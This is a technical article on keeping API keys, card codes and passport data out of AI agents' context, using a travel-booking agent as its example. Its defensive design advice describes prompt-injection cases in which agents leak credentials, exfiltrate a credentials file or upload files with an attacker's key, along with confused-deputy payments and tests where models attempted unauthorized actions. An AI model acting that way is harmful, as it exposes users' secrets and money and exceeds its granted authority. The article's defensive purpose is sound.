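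If the model writes the verification code into a tool call, any session file or monitoring trace that contains the code breaches the standard once the bank approves the payment. The provider's logs may hold the code too, and the agency can't delete those. The PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD)* explains that the ban on storing the code applies even where a business holds no card numbers, so filtering out the card number doesn't cure the breach. Filtering out the code itself is unreliable, since three digits look like any other short number.

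The standard doesn't mention transcripts. Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, notes that version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024 and doesn't cover AI agents. The nearest official parallel is a recorded phone call. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?* says that a recording that holds a verification code after authorization violates the requirement, and that companies that have the technology should suppress the recording while the customer gives the code. A text transcript is easier to search than a recording, so it would be odd to treat it more leniently.

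The rules are less clear on storing the code before authorization. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, can sensitive account data be stored before authorization?*, the standard sets no time limit but requires the code to be protected, and the card brands decide whether it can be stored at all. An agent that collects the code early and then spends an hour comparing flights therefore takes a risk even if it never completes a payment.

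The card number itself may be stored, but only with protection. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* says that the requirements for securing stored and transmitted card data apply equally to AI systems, so an unencrypted session file containing card numbers is hard to justify. It also suggests single-use card numbers and payment tokens for agents that make payments. A single-use number is of little use to someone who finds it in a log after the payment is complete.

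European law sets a general principle rather than a list of banned values. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, limits the processing of personal data to what is necessary for a specified purpose. The airline needs the passport number to issue the ticket, but a harness that resends the whole transcript processes the number again for the hotel booking and the thank-you email, which don't need it. If the agency then keeps the transcript to debug its software, it stores a passport number and a medical detail for a purpose that rarely requires either.

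The word "necessary" is open to argument, unlike the ban on verification codes. But if the redesigned tool can book the same flight without showing the model a passport number, the agency will struggle to explain why the old version had to show it.

### What hiding values costs

The model has no use for the characters in an API key. Developers sometimes object that an agent works worse when it can't see the data, but that objection barely applies to keys. If a login fails because the key has expired, code can report that without showing the key.

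Handles for cards and passports make tasks harder for the model to complete, because it has to keep track of the handles. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES, which hides untrusted data behind variable names, with an ordinary agent. With GPT-4o, the task completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower under FIDES, partly because the model confused the variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap was about 6 points. Both models are old, so the gap may well be smaller now. The form of the replacement also matters. Xia and Park found that agents failed nearly all tasks with generic redaction but did almost as well as normal when stand-ins kept the format of the original.

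Checks make the agent less flexible. It can ask only the questions that a developer foresaw, so if a hotel has an unusual rule about guests under 21 travelling with a parent, the agent has to stop and ask a person. This objection is wrong for passwords, since a generator creates them better than the model does.

A model has to see any value it must reason about. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, by how much the model had to read. Every travel task required a model to read some of the data. In 90% of them, a separate model with no access to tools could do the reading, and in the other 10% the main model had to see some of the data to choose its next step. The data included untrusted text, so these figures don't show how often an agent needs to read private details. Using a separate model defends against injected instructions, but it doesn't hide the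 text from whoever runs that model.

Hiding the details of the traveller's knee injury from the model can make the trip worse. The redesigned tool can request an aisle seat with extra legroom, which is probably enough for the airline. But a model that knows the injury is to the left knee can pick a seat with the aisle on the left, so the traveller can stretch that leg, and can avoid a connection that involves a long walk. The agency could add more seat options to the list, but it can't foresee every way an injury affects a journey. It has to choose between a somewhat worse trip and letting the model read the detail, and the traveller may well want a say.

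## Adding credentials to a request outside the model

The redesigned `book_flight` tool has no parameter for the airline's API key, but the airline still rejects any request without the key, so another component has to add it after the model has written the call. The choice of component determines who else can read the key.

### One booking, step by step

1. The model says what it wants to do. For a fixed tool like `book_flight`, the tool's name is enough, because the tool always uses the same connection. An agent that writes its own web requests also has to name a handle for the connection, such as `airline_test` or `airline_live`.
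2. Code checks the request against rules that the agency wrote. It confirms that the session may use this connection for this operation, and that the traveller and the card belong to the signed-in customer.
3. The request passes to the request boundary, a trusted component outside the model and outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent's own code runs. The boundary compares the destination with the connection's declared address, fetches the key from the vault and adds it to the request.
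4. The airline replies. Before the harness adds the result to the transcript, code removes any copy of the key and any field the model doesn't need.

The agency's record for the connection might look like this (the format is made up):

```yaml
airline_live:
  address: https://api.airline.example
  key: vault/airline-live
  send_key_as: header X-Api-Key
  allow:
    - POST /bookings
    - GET /bookings/{customers_own_booking}
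  redirects: refuse
  return_to_model: [confirmation, itinerary]
```

The "address" line sets up origin binding, which means the boundary attaches a credential only to requests going to one declared address. If an injected instruction makes the model name `airline_live` together with an attacker's web address, the boundary won't send the key there. The "redirects" line is also needed because a web server can answer a request by pointing to another address, and some programs then repeat the request there with the key still attached.

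### In the tool's own code

The simplest place for the key is the function that runs the tool. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* makes the same change as the `book_flight` redesign, for an agent that sends push notifications. The function reads the key when it runs, so the key is no longer an argument or part of the standing instructions. Auth0, which sells login services, points out that the key can be on the same machine as the agent, or even in the same process, as long as it never enters the context.

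This is probably enough for the agency's booking agent, which can only call the tools its developers gave it. The developers still have to make sure that no tool prints the key or includes it in an error message. Other parts of the harness can also record credentials. Foma (2026), a website whose stated author is an AI agent, reports seven Hermes Agent request dumps on the agent's own machine, each containing a working login key. In dumps made since November 2026, Hermes masks the header that holds the key.

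### Why an environment variable is weaker

A coding agent needs a different arrangement because it writes and runs programs. Developers often supply a key to those programs through an environment variable in the sandbox. This is less safe than keeping the key in a tool. The model doesn't see the value at first, but any program in the sandbox can read it, including one the model has just written, and a single command can print every environment variable into the transcript.

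*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports an accidental exposure of API keys in a test of four coding agents. The test harness had left four AI companies' keys in every agent's environment. In one run, the agent OpenCode, using a DeepSeek model, listed its environment and printed all four. That run involved no injected instruction, and no agent in the study used another company's key.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that if the harness copies a key from a secrets manager into the environment, code written by the agent can still read it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), shell commands inherit the secrets in Claude Code's environment whether or not they run in its sandbox. Claude Code can hide chosen variables from sandboxed commands, but that setting doesn't cover local MCP servers or other programs that run outside the sandbox.

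Credential files have the same weakness. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company, in which one agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys and another agent's credentials file could be read by any program on its machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal phishing exercise in February 2026, in which an employee gave Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. Claude Code sent the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. Keeping keys outside a model's sandbox prevents the model from sending them away.

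### In a proxy outside the sandbox

In this design, the sandbox contains only a stand-in for the key, and its web requests go through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to other computers. The agent's code can't read or change the proxy. Maiti puts the proxy in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy on the user's machine that overwrites the authentication header of outgoing requests. Inside Docker's sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the key contains a dummy value such as "proxy-managed".

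OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, uses stricter rules. Its documentation page *Providers* explains that a program in the sandbox sends a request containing a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real credential only if two checks succeed. The network policy must allow that program to contact the destination, and the credential's settings must include the host, port and path. If only the first check succeeds, the proxy refuses the request and logs a security finding that contains neither the secret nor the placeholder. With the built-in GitHub settings, for example, the proxy inserts a GitHub token only in requests to GitHub's two listed addresses.

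An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Providers v2* listed OpenShell's second check as future work. In that version of OpenShell, the declared addresses affected where a sandbox could connect, but not which of those destinations could receive a credential. An operator can test an installed copy for this check by sending a fake key's placeholder to a permitted address that shouldn't receive that key.

A proxy can add a key only to traffic it can read. OpenShell can insert one into a request's header, web address or, if the operator allows it, body, but only when the connection uses HTTP, the protocol of the web. The `psql` command in the earlier example connects to the database over another protocol, so the agency would need a tool that runs the query and keeps the password in its own code.

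Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a similar service for agents that Anthropic hosts. If a program sends a placeholder to a host that isn't on the credential's list, the service forwards the placeholder unchanged. The recipient gets a useless string, so the key is safe, but a refusal like OpenShell's makes an attempted theft easier to notice. Developers can also allow every host, which removes origin binding.

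By default, Anthropic replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body of a request. Replacing them in the body is riskier, because the agent often builds the body from text it has read. An injected instruction could make the agent post a comment containing the placeholder on a permitted website. The proxy would then insert the real key, and the site would publish it. Most services accept a key in a header, so developers can usually turn off replacement in the body.

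### Delegated access through OAuth

Suppose a traveller wants the agent to use her own account with the airline. With OAuth, a standard for delegated access, she logs in on the airline's site and approves limited access, and the airline gives the agency an access token, a temporary credential. The agency never handles her password, and the token covers only her bookings, whereas the agency's API key may open every customer's. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend using OAuth for each user instead of shared administrator tokens, and using separate credentials for reading and writing.

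OAuth limits what a credential can do, but a tool or proxy still has to add the token to requests without showing it to the model. The refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens, needs more care because it usually lasts longer. OpenShell keeps it in a gateway outside the sandbox. The gateway obtains new access tokens, and the sandbox receives only placeholders. Anthropic's vaults can also refresh tokens for the agent. The address for refresh requests is fixed once the credential is created, because changing it could send the refresh token to an attacker.

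The travel agency may well need all three placements. Its booking tool can keep the airline key in its own code, the agency's developers need a proxy for their coding agent, and access to travellers' personal accounts needs OAuth.

### The experiments by Kenney and colleagues

Kenney and colleagues tested a request boundary from inside a sandbox, using their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault. They predicted the result of each probe in advance. On September 27, 2026, they ran two experiments, each with one connector. A connector is the vault's record of an address, a credential and the header that carries the credential. The code in the sandbox received only the connector's identifier.

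The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an online database of economic statistics. The code searched for keys in its environment variables, in 12 common locations for credential files and in folders where systems often place secrets. It also tried to reach the services that give temporary credentials to programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Finally, it called FRED, three echo services (websites that send back the requests they receive) and two unrelated APIs.

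In the second experiment, the code queried GitHub to find which account it was logged in to, and inspected the request's headers before sending it. It also searched its environment again and called two echo services and an unrelated API.

The call to GitHub was the positive control, a test that should succeed if the vault works. GitHub accepted the request and identified the account, although the code had supplied no key. The calls to echo services and unrelated APIs were negative controls, since those services should not receive the key. The echo services returned no authorization header, and OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error. The positive control was needed because a vault that never added a key would also have passed the negative controls.

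All 16 scored probes produced the expected security outcome. They covered seven control domains, including environment variables, credential files and access to cloud identities. Five probes tested whether the vault added the key only for the declared host, and each of the other six domains had one or two probes.

The call to FRED failed because the connector was set up to send the key in an authorization header. FRED expects the key in the web address and returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately, as a failure to work rather than a leak. The failure also weakens the first experiment. Because the FRED connector never logged in, the absence of the key from the echo services' replies can't show that the vault would have withheld a key it was able to send. Most of the evidence for origin binding comes from the GitHub experiment.

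The researchers ran only a small number of probes and chose them to check particular properties, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the vault leaks. They did not test redirects, theft of a token during an OAuth refresh, browser tools or a declared destination that an attacker has taken over. They also did not test DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to one machine when software checks it and to another when the software connects. They did not verify how the vault encrypts stored keys or isolates customers from one another.

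The experiments also didn't test the fourth step of the design. Neither used an echo service as its declared address, so the results don't show whether the vault removes a key that a permitted destination sends back. Little other evidence fills these gaps. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes designs in which agents never hold long-lived secrets as an open research direction, and finds a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic conditions.

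### Where the key can still reach the model

The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, warns that a permitted service can reflect credentials back to the agent. A sample in OpenAI's *Shell* uses this setup, with an echo service as the declared destination for a dummy key and a prompt asking the model to report what comes back. OpenAI says that raw secrets don't appear in the model's context, but doesn't say whether its proxy removes them from replies. NVIDIA says that OpenShell doesn't rewrite responses.

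An ordinary API can cause the same problem if its error messages quote the key. A filter at the request boundary can catch many such copies because it has the exact value to search for, though it should also check for encoded forms. Returning only named fields, as in the agency's connection record, is safer because it drops everything else.

Other tools are meant to return a credential. A cloud provider's "create access key" operation returns the new secret, and some services exchange a long-lived secret for a session token. Anthropic warns that its vaults replace values only in outgoing requests, so a newly issued token arrives in the sandbox in plain text. Code outside the sandbox should make the exchange and store the result, as the `create_hotel_account` function does with a new password.

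Setting up a connection requires the raw key. Docker warns against typing it into a command, because the shell can save it in its history and other programs can read it. If a developer asks a coding agent to run that command, the model also receives the key before any protection is in place. A person should therefore enter the key without going through the agent.

A placeholder doesn't work in some programs because they check the key's format when they start or use the key to compute a signature. Developers who run into this may be tempted to put the real key back into the sandbox. Docker has an experimental option that lets the developer choose a placeholder in the expected format. For requests to Amazon's cloud, OpenShell's proxy can compute the signature itself.

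### Misusing a connection without seeing the key

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email caused the request.

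*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) shows how a check on each call can stop a harmful action. The experiment used a fixed tool call, written as if by a compromised model, that changed the account receiving a simulated merchant's payouts. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, ran the call with its default settings. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic built, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. Neither outcome depended on the model seeing a key.

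ScopeGate checks each call for the tool's name, permitted values, any limit on the amount and protection against repeated payments, and refuses any call that fails. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and allowed ten legitimate calls. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number" because the comparison with the limit didn't catch it, so even a simple rule needs tests with unusual values.

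The operator must set the rules, because if the model could add an account to the approved list, someone could persuade it to do so. For the travel agency, the code can also require the fare to match a recent quote and allow only one booking per confirmation.

Some models attempt such misuse much more often than others. Mellafe Zuvic reports a related test of 27 models in which 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. The test ran in a sandbox, with instructions that presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. The newest models may resist more often, but a check outside the model works the same way whichever model writes the call.

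Origin binding is too coarse for a service that offers many operations at one address. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a GitHub token for one project. The same API domain also accepts public posts, so a manipulated agent could publish private code without sending the token anywhere unusual. Zhao's system limits each credential to certain operations and paths, such as reading and posting within one project. It also scans outgoing text for keys and placeholders, because they could leak through a permitted comment field. In the airline's case, permission to create a booking should not include permission to cancel one.

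An attacker can also supply a key. Anthropic describes a case in which instructions hidden in a file led its Cowork agent to upload a user's files to Anthropic's own API, using the attacker's key. The network rules allowed the upload because the agent needs that API to function. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that lets through only requests with the session's own token. The company now treats allowing an address as granting access to every function available there.

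Kenney and colleagues' scores for eight threats show the limits of a vault. They multiplied likelihood by impact, for a maximum score of 25. With the vault, the score for pasting a secret into a prompt falls from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection falls from 25 to 12, and the score for a connection with too much authority falls only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgments.

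Because of these remaining risks, they call the design necessary but not sufficient. It keeps the key out of the places that would copy it, but the agency still needs to keep permissions narrow, check each action, get human approval for serious ones, keep logs clean and replace keys regularly. "Necessary" is a little strong if it means that a vault product is required, since a fixed tool can keep a key out of the context without one. Human approval also has limits. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, so the agency should ask only about actions that matter, such as cancelling a flight.

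### Agents that manage servers

A harness can send the headers of a web request, including a login key, without showing them to the model. Foma objects that an agent acting on someone's infrastructure has to see the credentials, so every record of what the agent saw will contain them. But one of Foma's own examples, the Hermes dumps, doesn't support this. Those dumps contained a login key because the error handler had saved the headers of web requests, which the model doesn't need to do its work.

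Much infrastructure work needs the use of a credential but not its characters:

| Task | What the agent can use instead of the raw value |
|---|---|
| Call a cloud service's API | A placeholder that the proxy replaces |
| Send a signed request to Amazon's cloud | A proxy that signs it |
| Upload code over SSH, a protocol for secure remote access | A key agent outside the sandbox that signs on request |
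| Install a program that needs a database password | A reference that the server looks up when the program starts |
| Check whether two servers have the same key | A tool that compares them and answers yes or no |
| Replace an old key | A tool that stores the new key and returns a handle |

Docker already offers the SSH arrangement. Programs in its sandbox can request signatures from a key agent on the user's machine, but they can't read or copy the private key. A manipulated AI agent could still request a signature for a harmful upload, so the key should give access only to the repositories the task involves.

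Hiding a secret behind a handle achieves little when the agent has full control of the machine that uses the secret. An agent with administrator rights on a server, for example, can read the server's configuration files and the memory of its programs. Some repairs also require reading the raw value, such as when an old program keeps its password in a damaged configuration file. Moving hundreds of secrets out of configuration files may require it too, if nobody has written a tool for the job.

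In other cases, the agent sees the key only because nobody has built a tool to check it without showing it. For example, if a login fails because someone pasted a space after the key, a small tool could report the space without revealing the key. Writing such a tool takes time, and a developer fixing a broken server at night may reasonably let the agent read the file that contains the key. The developer should replace the key once the server works, because the transcript now contains the old one.

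## Collecting sensitive values directly from the user

A vault can supply a card number for a booking only if someone has stored it there. A developer can enter the airline's API key before any agent runs, but the card number has to come from the traveller, often halfway through a conversation. If the agent asks for it in the chat, the answer goes into the transcript. Out-of-band collection gets the value from the user by a route that avoids both the model and the harness.

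The simplest version needs no special protocol. The traveller adds a card on the agency's website, as in any online shop, and the agent gets the handle `card_1`. A protocol helps when a tool turns out to need a card mid-task, or when different companies wrote the tool and the harness.

### Form mode and URL mode

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool provider runs an MCP server, and the harness contains an MCP client that passes the model's calls to the server and returns the results.

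A server can also ask the user for input, which MCP calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes. In form mode, the server sends a short message and a list of fields, and the client shows them as a form and returns the answers to the server. In URL mode, the server sends the address of a web page where the user enters the value, and the client learns only that the user agreed to open the page.

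*Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide from the web hosting company Vercel, describes form answers as also passing through the model's context. The specification doesn't require that, since a client can send the answers straight to the server without showing them to the model. But the specification also doesn't prevent a client from logging the answers or adding them to the transcript, and the server can't tell which clients do.

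Servers must use URL mode, not form mode, to request "passwords, API keys, access tokens, or payment credentials". The specification defines sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions, and leaves names and email addresses to the server's discretion. The traveller's card number is clearly covered. The passport number and the knee injury do not grant access to anything, so a server could ask for both in a form without breaking this rule. The agency would do better to collect the passport number in URL mode as well, because a passport is harder to replace than a card.

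### One card, message by message

Suppose the agency offers `book_flight` through its own MCP server, in a version without a card parameter, and the customer has no saved card.

1. The model calls `book_flight`. The client forwards the call and declares in the same request that it supports URL mode.
2. The server finds no card and returns a request for input instead of a booking.
3. The client shows which server is asking, why, and the full address of the page. The customer can accept, decline or dismiss the request.
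4. If the customer accepts, the client opens the page in a browser window that neither it nor the model can read. It then repeats the original call, adding the customer's "accept".
5. The page checks that the person who opened it is the customer whose agent made the call. Only then does it show the card form.
6. The customer types the card number, and the server stores it under that customer's account.
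7. The server answers the repeated call. It can hold the call until the customer finishes, or return another request for input if the card is still missing. Once it has the card, it books the flight and returns the confirmation number.

The server's reply in step 2 might look like this (the values are made up):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
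    "inputRequests": {
      "card": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "url",
          "url": "https://pay.agency.example/cards/new",
          "message": "Add a card to pay for this flight."
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "SIGNED-STRING-FROM-SERVER"
  }
}
```

In step 4 the client sends the following, along with some routine information about itself:

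```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_flight",
    "arguments": {
      "from": "LIS",
      "to": "YYZ",
      "date": "2027-02-11",
      "traveller": "traveller_1",
      "seat": "aisle_legroom"
    },
    "inputResponses": {"card": {"action": "accept"}},
    "requestState": "SIGNED-STRING-FROM-SERVER"
  }
}
```

Neither message contains the card number. The "accept" doesn't mean the customer has entered a card, or even that the page loaded. The server gets the outcome directly if it runs the page, or otherwise from the company that does, and the client gets it from the response to the repeated call. Clients should also let the user retry or cancel manually, in case the booking stalls.

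The `requestState` string lets the server recognise the repeated call without storing anything in between. Because the string passes through the client, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat it as attacker-controlled. If it affects access or business logic, the server must protect it against tampering, for example with a cryptographic signature. It should also contain the user's identity, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request. These measures don't stop someone from reusing the string before it expires, so the agency's server needs its own check against booking the flight twice.

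The identity check in step 5 prevents one kind of phishing. Suppose Alice starts a booking and sends the link for the card page to Bob, another customer of the agency. Bob trusts the agency's address and enters his card. Without the check, the server would save Bob's card to Alice's account, and Alice could fly at his expense. The specification's own example involves access to an outside account instead of a card. The specification suggests comparing the login cookie in the browser with the identity of the user whose client made the request. The check must also still work if an attacker edits the link.

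The main requirements for URL mode are:

| Party | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Keep credentials and personal data out of the link; never send a link that already gives access to a protected resource; verify that the same user starts and finishes | Use an encrypted (HTTPS) address |
| Client | Show the full address and get consent before opening it; never fetch the page or its metadata in advance; open it where neither the client nor the model can read the page or the user's typing | Highlight the domain; warn about suspicious addresses |

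On an iPhone, for example, an app may open the page in Apple's `SFSafariViewController`, but not in `WKWebView`, which lets the app inspect the page.

URL mode hides the card number from the model and the client, but not from whoever runs the page. If the agency runs it, the card payment rules apply to the agency's server. The agency can avoid handling the number by linking to a page run by its payment processor. *URL Elicitation* (Barbettini, 2026), a set of conference slides, shows such a payment, in which the browser page can notify the MCP server at the end.

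### What changed in July 2026

MCP added form mode in June 2025 and URL mode in the November 25, 2025 version. The July 28, 2026 version kept the ban on requesting credentials in forms and the rules on consent and identity, but changed how messages are sent. The table compares Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) with the current rules.

| | November 25, 2025 | July 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
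| How the server asks | Sends its own request to the client, or rejects the call with error −32042 | Returns a request for input as the answer to the call |
| How it matches the request to the outcome | An `elicitationId` in the request | Its own identifier, usually inside `requestState` |
| How the client learns the outcome | From an optional completion notice, or by retrying | By retrying the call |
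| When the client declares support | Once, when it connects | With every request |

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the completion notice no longer fits because the client now learns the outcome by retrying. The change makes servers easier to run, since any copy of the server can answer the retry. But a server written for the November version won't work with a client that supports only the July version, so an agency that serves both kinds of client needs separate code for each.

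### Tool arguments copied into HTTP headers

The July version also added a place where tool arguments can leak. A server can mark a parameter in a tool's schema with `x-mcp-header`. A client that connects over the web, using Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, must then copy the argument into a request header as well as the body, so that load balancers and similar equipment can route the request without reading the body. In the specification's example, a database tool's region becomes the header `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`.

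If a developer marked `passport_number` in the same way, every booking would carry the number in a header. Any equipment that decrypts the traffic can read the headers and may log them. Some header values are encoded in Base64, which anyone can decode.

The Model Context Protocol page on tools says that developers "SHOULD NOT" mark passwords, API keys, tokens or personal data with `x-mcp-header`. This is only a recommendation to servers, but clients must copy any marked value into a header. Clients must also reject a tool whose markings are malformed, but that check won't catch a correctly formatted marking on a passport number. The agency should therefore search the schemas of every outside server it uses for `x-mcp-header`. In its own redesigned tool, a header could reveal nothing more sensitive than `traveller_1` or a seat type.

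### Passwords and cards in a browser agent

Some airlines have no API for the agency to use, so the agent has to book through their websites. A browser agent does this by reading a page's text or a screenshot, then clicking and typing. If the agent types a password itself, the password is a tool argument like any other, so the user or another program has to fill in the field instead.

Password managers can do this with autofill. The agent reaches the login page and requests a login for that site. The password manager compares the page's domain with the one saved for the login, gets the user's approval and fills in the fields. The agent then presses the login button. The domain check resembles origin binding, and it works even when a fake page would fool both the model and the user.

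1Password introduced a service of this type in October 2025 with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. The user approves the request, and the login reaches the browser through an encrypted channel that bypasses the model. Google designed Chrome's agent to ask before signing in with the browser's password manager, and says the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

The other method is to hand control to the user. The agent stops at the login or payment page, the user types the values, and the agent then continues. OpenAI has offered this since it launched its Operator agent in January 2025, and says it doesn't take screenshots or collect what the user types while the user has control. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's typing still passed through them, even though the model didn't read it. The user can also log in once and let the agent work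 in the open session, which keeps the password from the agent but gives it whatever access the session allows.

Both methods protect a value while somebody enters it. The agent then has to look at the page again to continue, and the value may still be there:

| What the agent reads next | What it may contain |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | A card or passport number, which most sites show as ordinary text; a password if somebody has clicked "show password" |
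| Page text, or the description that browsers build for screen readers | The current contents of form fields |
| Output of a script that the agent runs on the page | Any field the script can reach, including a password that appears as dots |
| The following page | A booking summary with the passport number, or an error that repeats a rejected value |
| The page's address | Form values, if the site puts them there |

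Pausing screenshots during a takeover doesn't hide the card details if the user returns control while the form is still on screen. The user should submit the form first, and the next page needs checking for card details too. With autofill, the software can fill in and submit the form in one step, so the agent doesn't see the completed form.

Some tools also filter what the agent reads. Browser Use, an open-source toolkit for browser agents, replaces known secrets in the page text with their names. That filter doesn't work on images, so the project recommends turning off screenshots when handling sensitive data. Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers, can cover chosen parts of a page in screenshots. Developers have to identify those parts in advance, and a site redesign can move the sensitive data outside them.

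MCP's URL mode has the same weakness if the harness controls the user's browser. Opening a card page in a tab the agent can read breaks the rule against inspection, even if the client carefully asked for consent. The page should open in a separate browser or on the customer's phone. The agency can test any of these arrangements with its usual search for fake values, as long as it checks the images too.

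### Payment tokens with built-in limits

A payment token is a string that stands for a card and that a payment company can use to charge the card. Unlike a card number, it can have limits that the payment company enforces, such as a single merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, uses such tokens for purchases made through AI assistants. A purchase works as follows:

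1. The customer chooses a saved card in the assistant's app and confirms the order.
2. The app, not the model, sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor with an "allowance", which states what the token may pay for.
3. The processor stores the card and returns a token.
4. The app sends the token to the merchant with the order.
5. The merchant asks the processor to charge the token. The processor checks the charge against the allowance.

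For a flight that costs €800, the allowance could be:

```json
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 84000,
  "currency": "eur",
  "checkout_session_id": "order_17",
  "merchant_id": "example_airline",
  "expires_at": "2027-01-15T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The amount is in cents, so the airline can charge up to €840. Somebody who finds this token in a log can't spend it at another shop, and it becomes useless after the payment or the deadline. A stolen card number may work at thousands of shops until the bank blocks it.

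The €40 margin covers a small fare increase. A tighter limit would reduce the possible loss but interrupt more bookings, because the customer has to approve a new token whenever the fare exceeds the limit. Even with the token, an agent following an injected instruction could book the wrong flight on the same airline for less than €840, so the customer needs to see the route and date before approving.

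The app still has to collect the card details once, and the merchant and its processor have to support the protocol. There is no equivalent for the passport number, because the airline needs the number itself.

### Phishing, missing support and values in the chat

A malicious MCP server can send a link to its own page and ask for card details there. The client has to show the address, but it doesn't have to verify who owns the page, and many people will miss a domain with one letter changed. Vercel points out that the specification leaves further signs of trust to each client. An injected instruction could also make the model write a fake payment link in an ordinary chat message, where the rules for elicitation don't apply. Customers who are used to paying through links from an agent may well click it. The agency can help by always using the same payment address, telling customers what it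 is, and letting them reach the page from its website without a link from the agent.

Many clients can't open a URL-mode request at all. Vercel's comparison, based mainly on the products' documentation and code, gives the position in August 2026:

| Client | URL mode |
|---|---|
| VS Code, OpenAI Codex, Cloudflare Agents SDK | Supported |
| Claude Code | Documented, but a user had reported that it failed |
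| Cursor, GitHub Copilot CLI | Not documented |
| Goose, Vercel AI SDK | Form mode only |
| Gemini CLI, Claude.ai | No elicitation of either kind |

The table may be out of date, and it doesn't show whether the supporting clients follow the rules on consent and inspection. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that the company's products would support the new version, but that doesn't mean each of them will offer URL mode.

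If URL mode isn't available, the developer still shouldn't use a form or have the model ask for the card. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them in, explicitly forbids falling back to a form for sensitive values. The agent must use another safe method or let the operation fail. MCP's rules have the same effect, because a server may not request a card in a form or use a mode that the client hasn't declared. The agency's server can return an error with instructions for the customer to add a card on the website and try again.

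Some customers will type their card number into the chat anyway, because it is quicker or because the model asked for it when the payment page failed. Instructing the model never to ask for card numbers helps only with the second cause. The chat window can check messages for card numbers, which have a known length and a built-in check digit, and offer the payment page instead. This check has to run before the message reaches the harness. It will catch few passport numbers, because their formats vary by country.

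A later tool call can also expose a value that was collected privately. If the agency's `get_booking` tool returns the airline's full record, the passport number the traveller entered on a private page appears in the transcript the first time somebody asks about the flight. MCP bars servers from sending the client credentials they obtained through URL mode, but a passport number isn't a credential. Every tool that can read the stored value, including any the agency adds later, therefore needs the same limit on returned fields as `book_flight`.

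## Replacing sensitive values with placeholders

The agency can limit the fields that its own tools return, but it can't control the emails, web pages and command output that an agent reads. A customer may mention her passport number in a long email, and the agent needs the rest of that email. Software on the agency's side can replace the number with a placeholder before the harness sends the text to the model, and put the real number back when a tool needs it. The proxies that add API keys do something similar, but they work with keys that somebody registered in advance, while this software has to find the sensitive values in the text first.

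### The cycle

1. The software scans everything that is about to enter the transcript, including tool results and files, and finds the passport number.
2. It saves the number in a table on the agency's own machine, next to a placeholder such as `PASSPORT_1`.
3. The model reads the email with `PASSPORT_1` in it, and writes `PASSPORT_1` in its tool call.
4. Just before a permitted tool runs, the software looks up the placeholder and inserts the real number.
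5. The airline's reply may repeat the number, so the software scans the reply and replaces the number again.

The harness may still resend the tool call 37 times, but each copy contains only the placeholder. If the agency deletes the placeholder's row from the table, nobody can recover the number from any of those copies.

Many redaction tools stop after the third step. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures what the last two steps add, using a system called TVM. In one test, a remote model wrote queries for a hospital database while TVM hid patient identifiers and similar values. The model completed 4.83% of the tasks when TVM didn't restore the values, and 84.17% when it did. In a second test, with a shopping tool, one-way masking hid the values at first, but some reappeared in search results. Up to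 22.67% of those runs exposed a protected value to the model's provider. A version of TVM that also cleaned the results reduced this to 0.67%.

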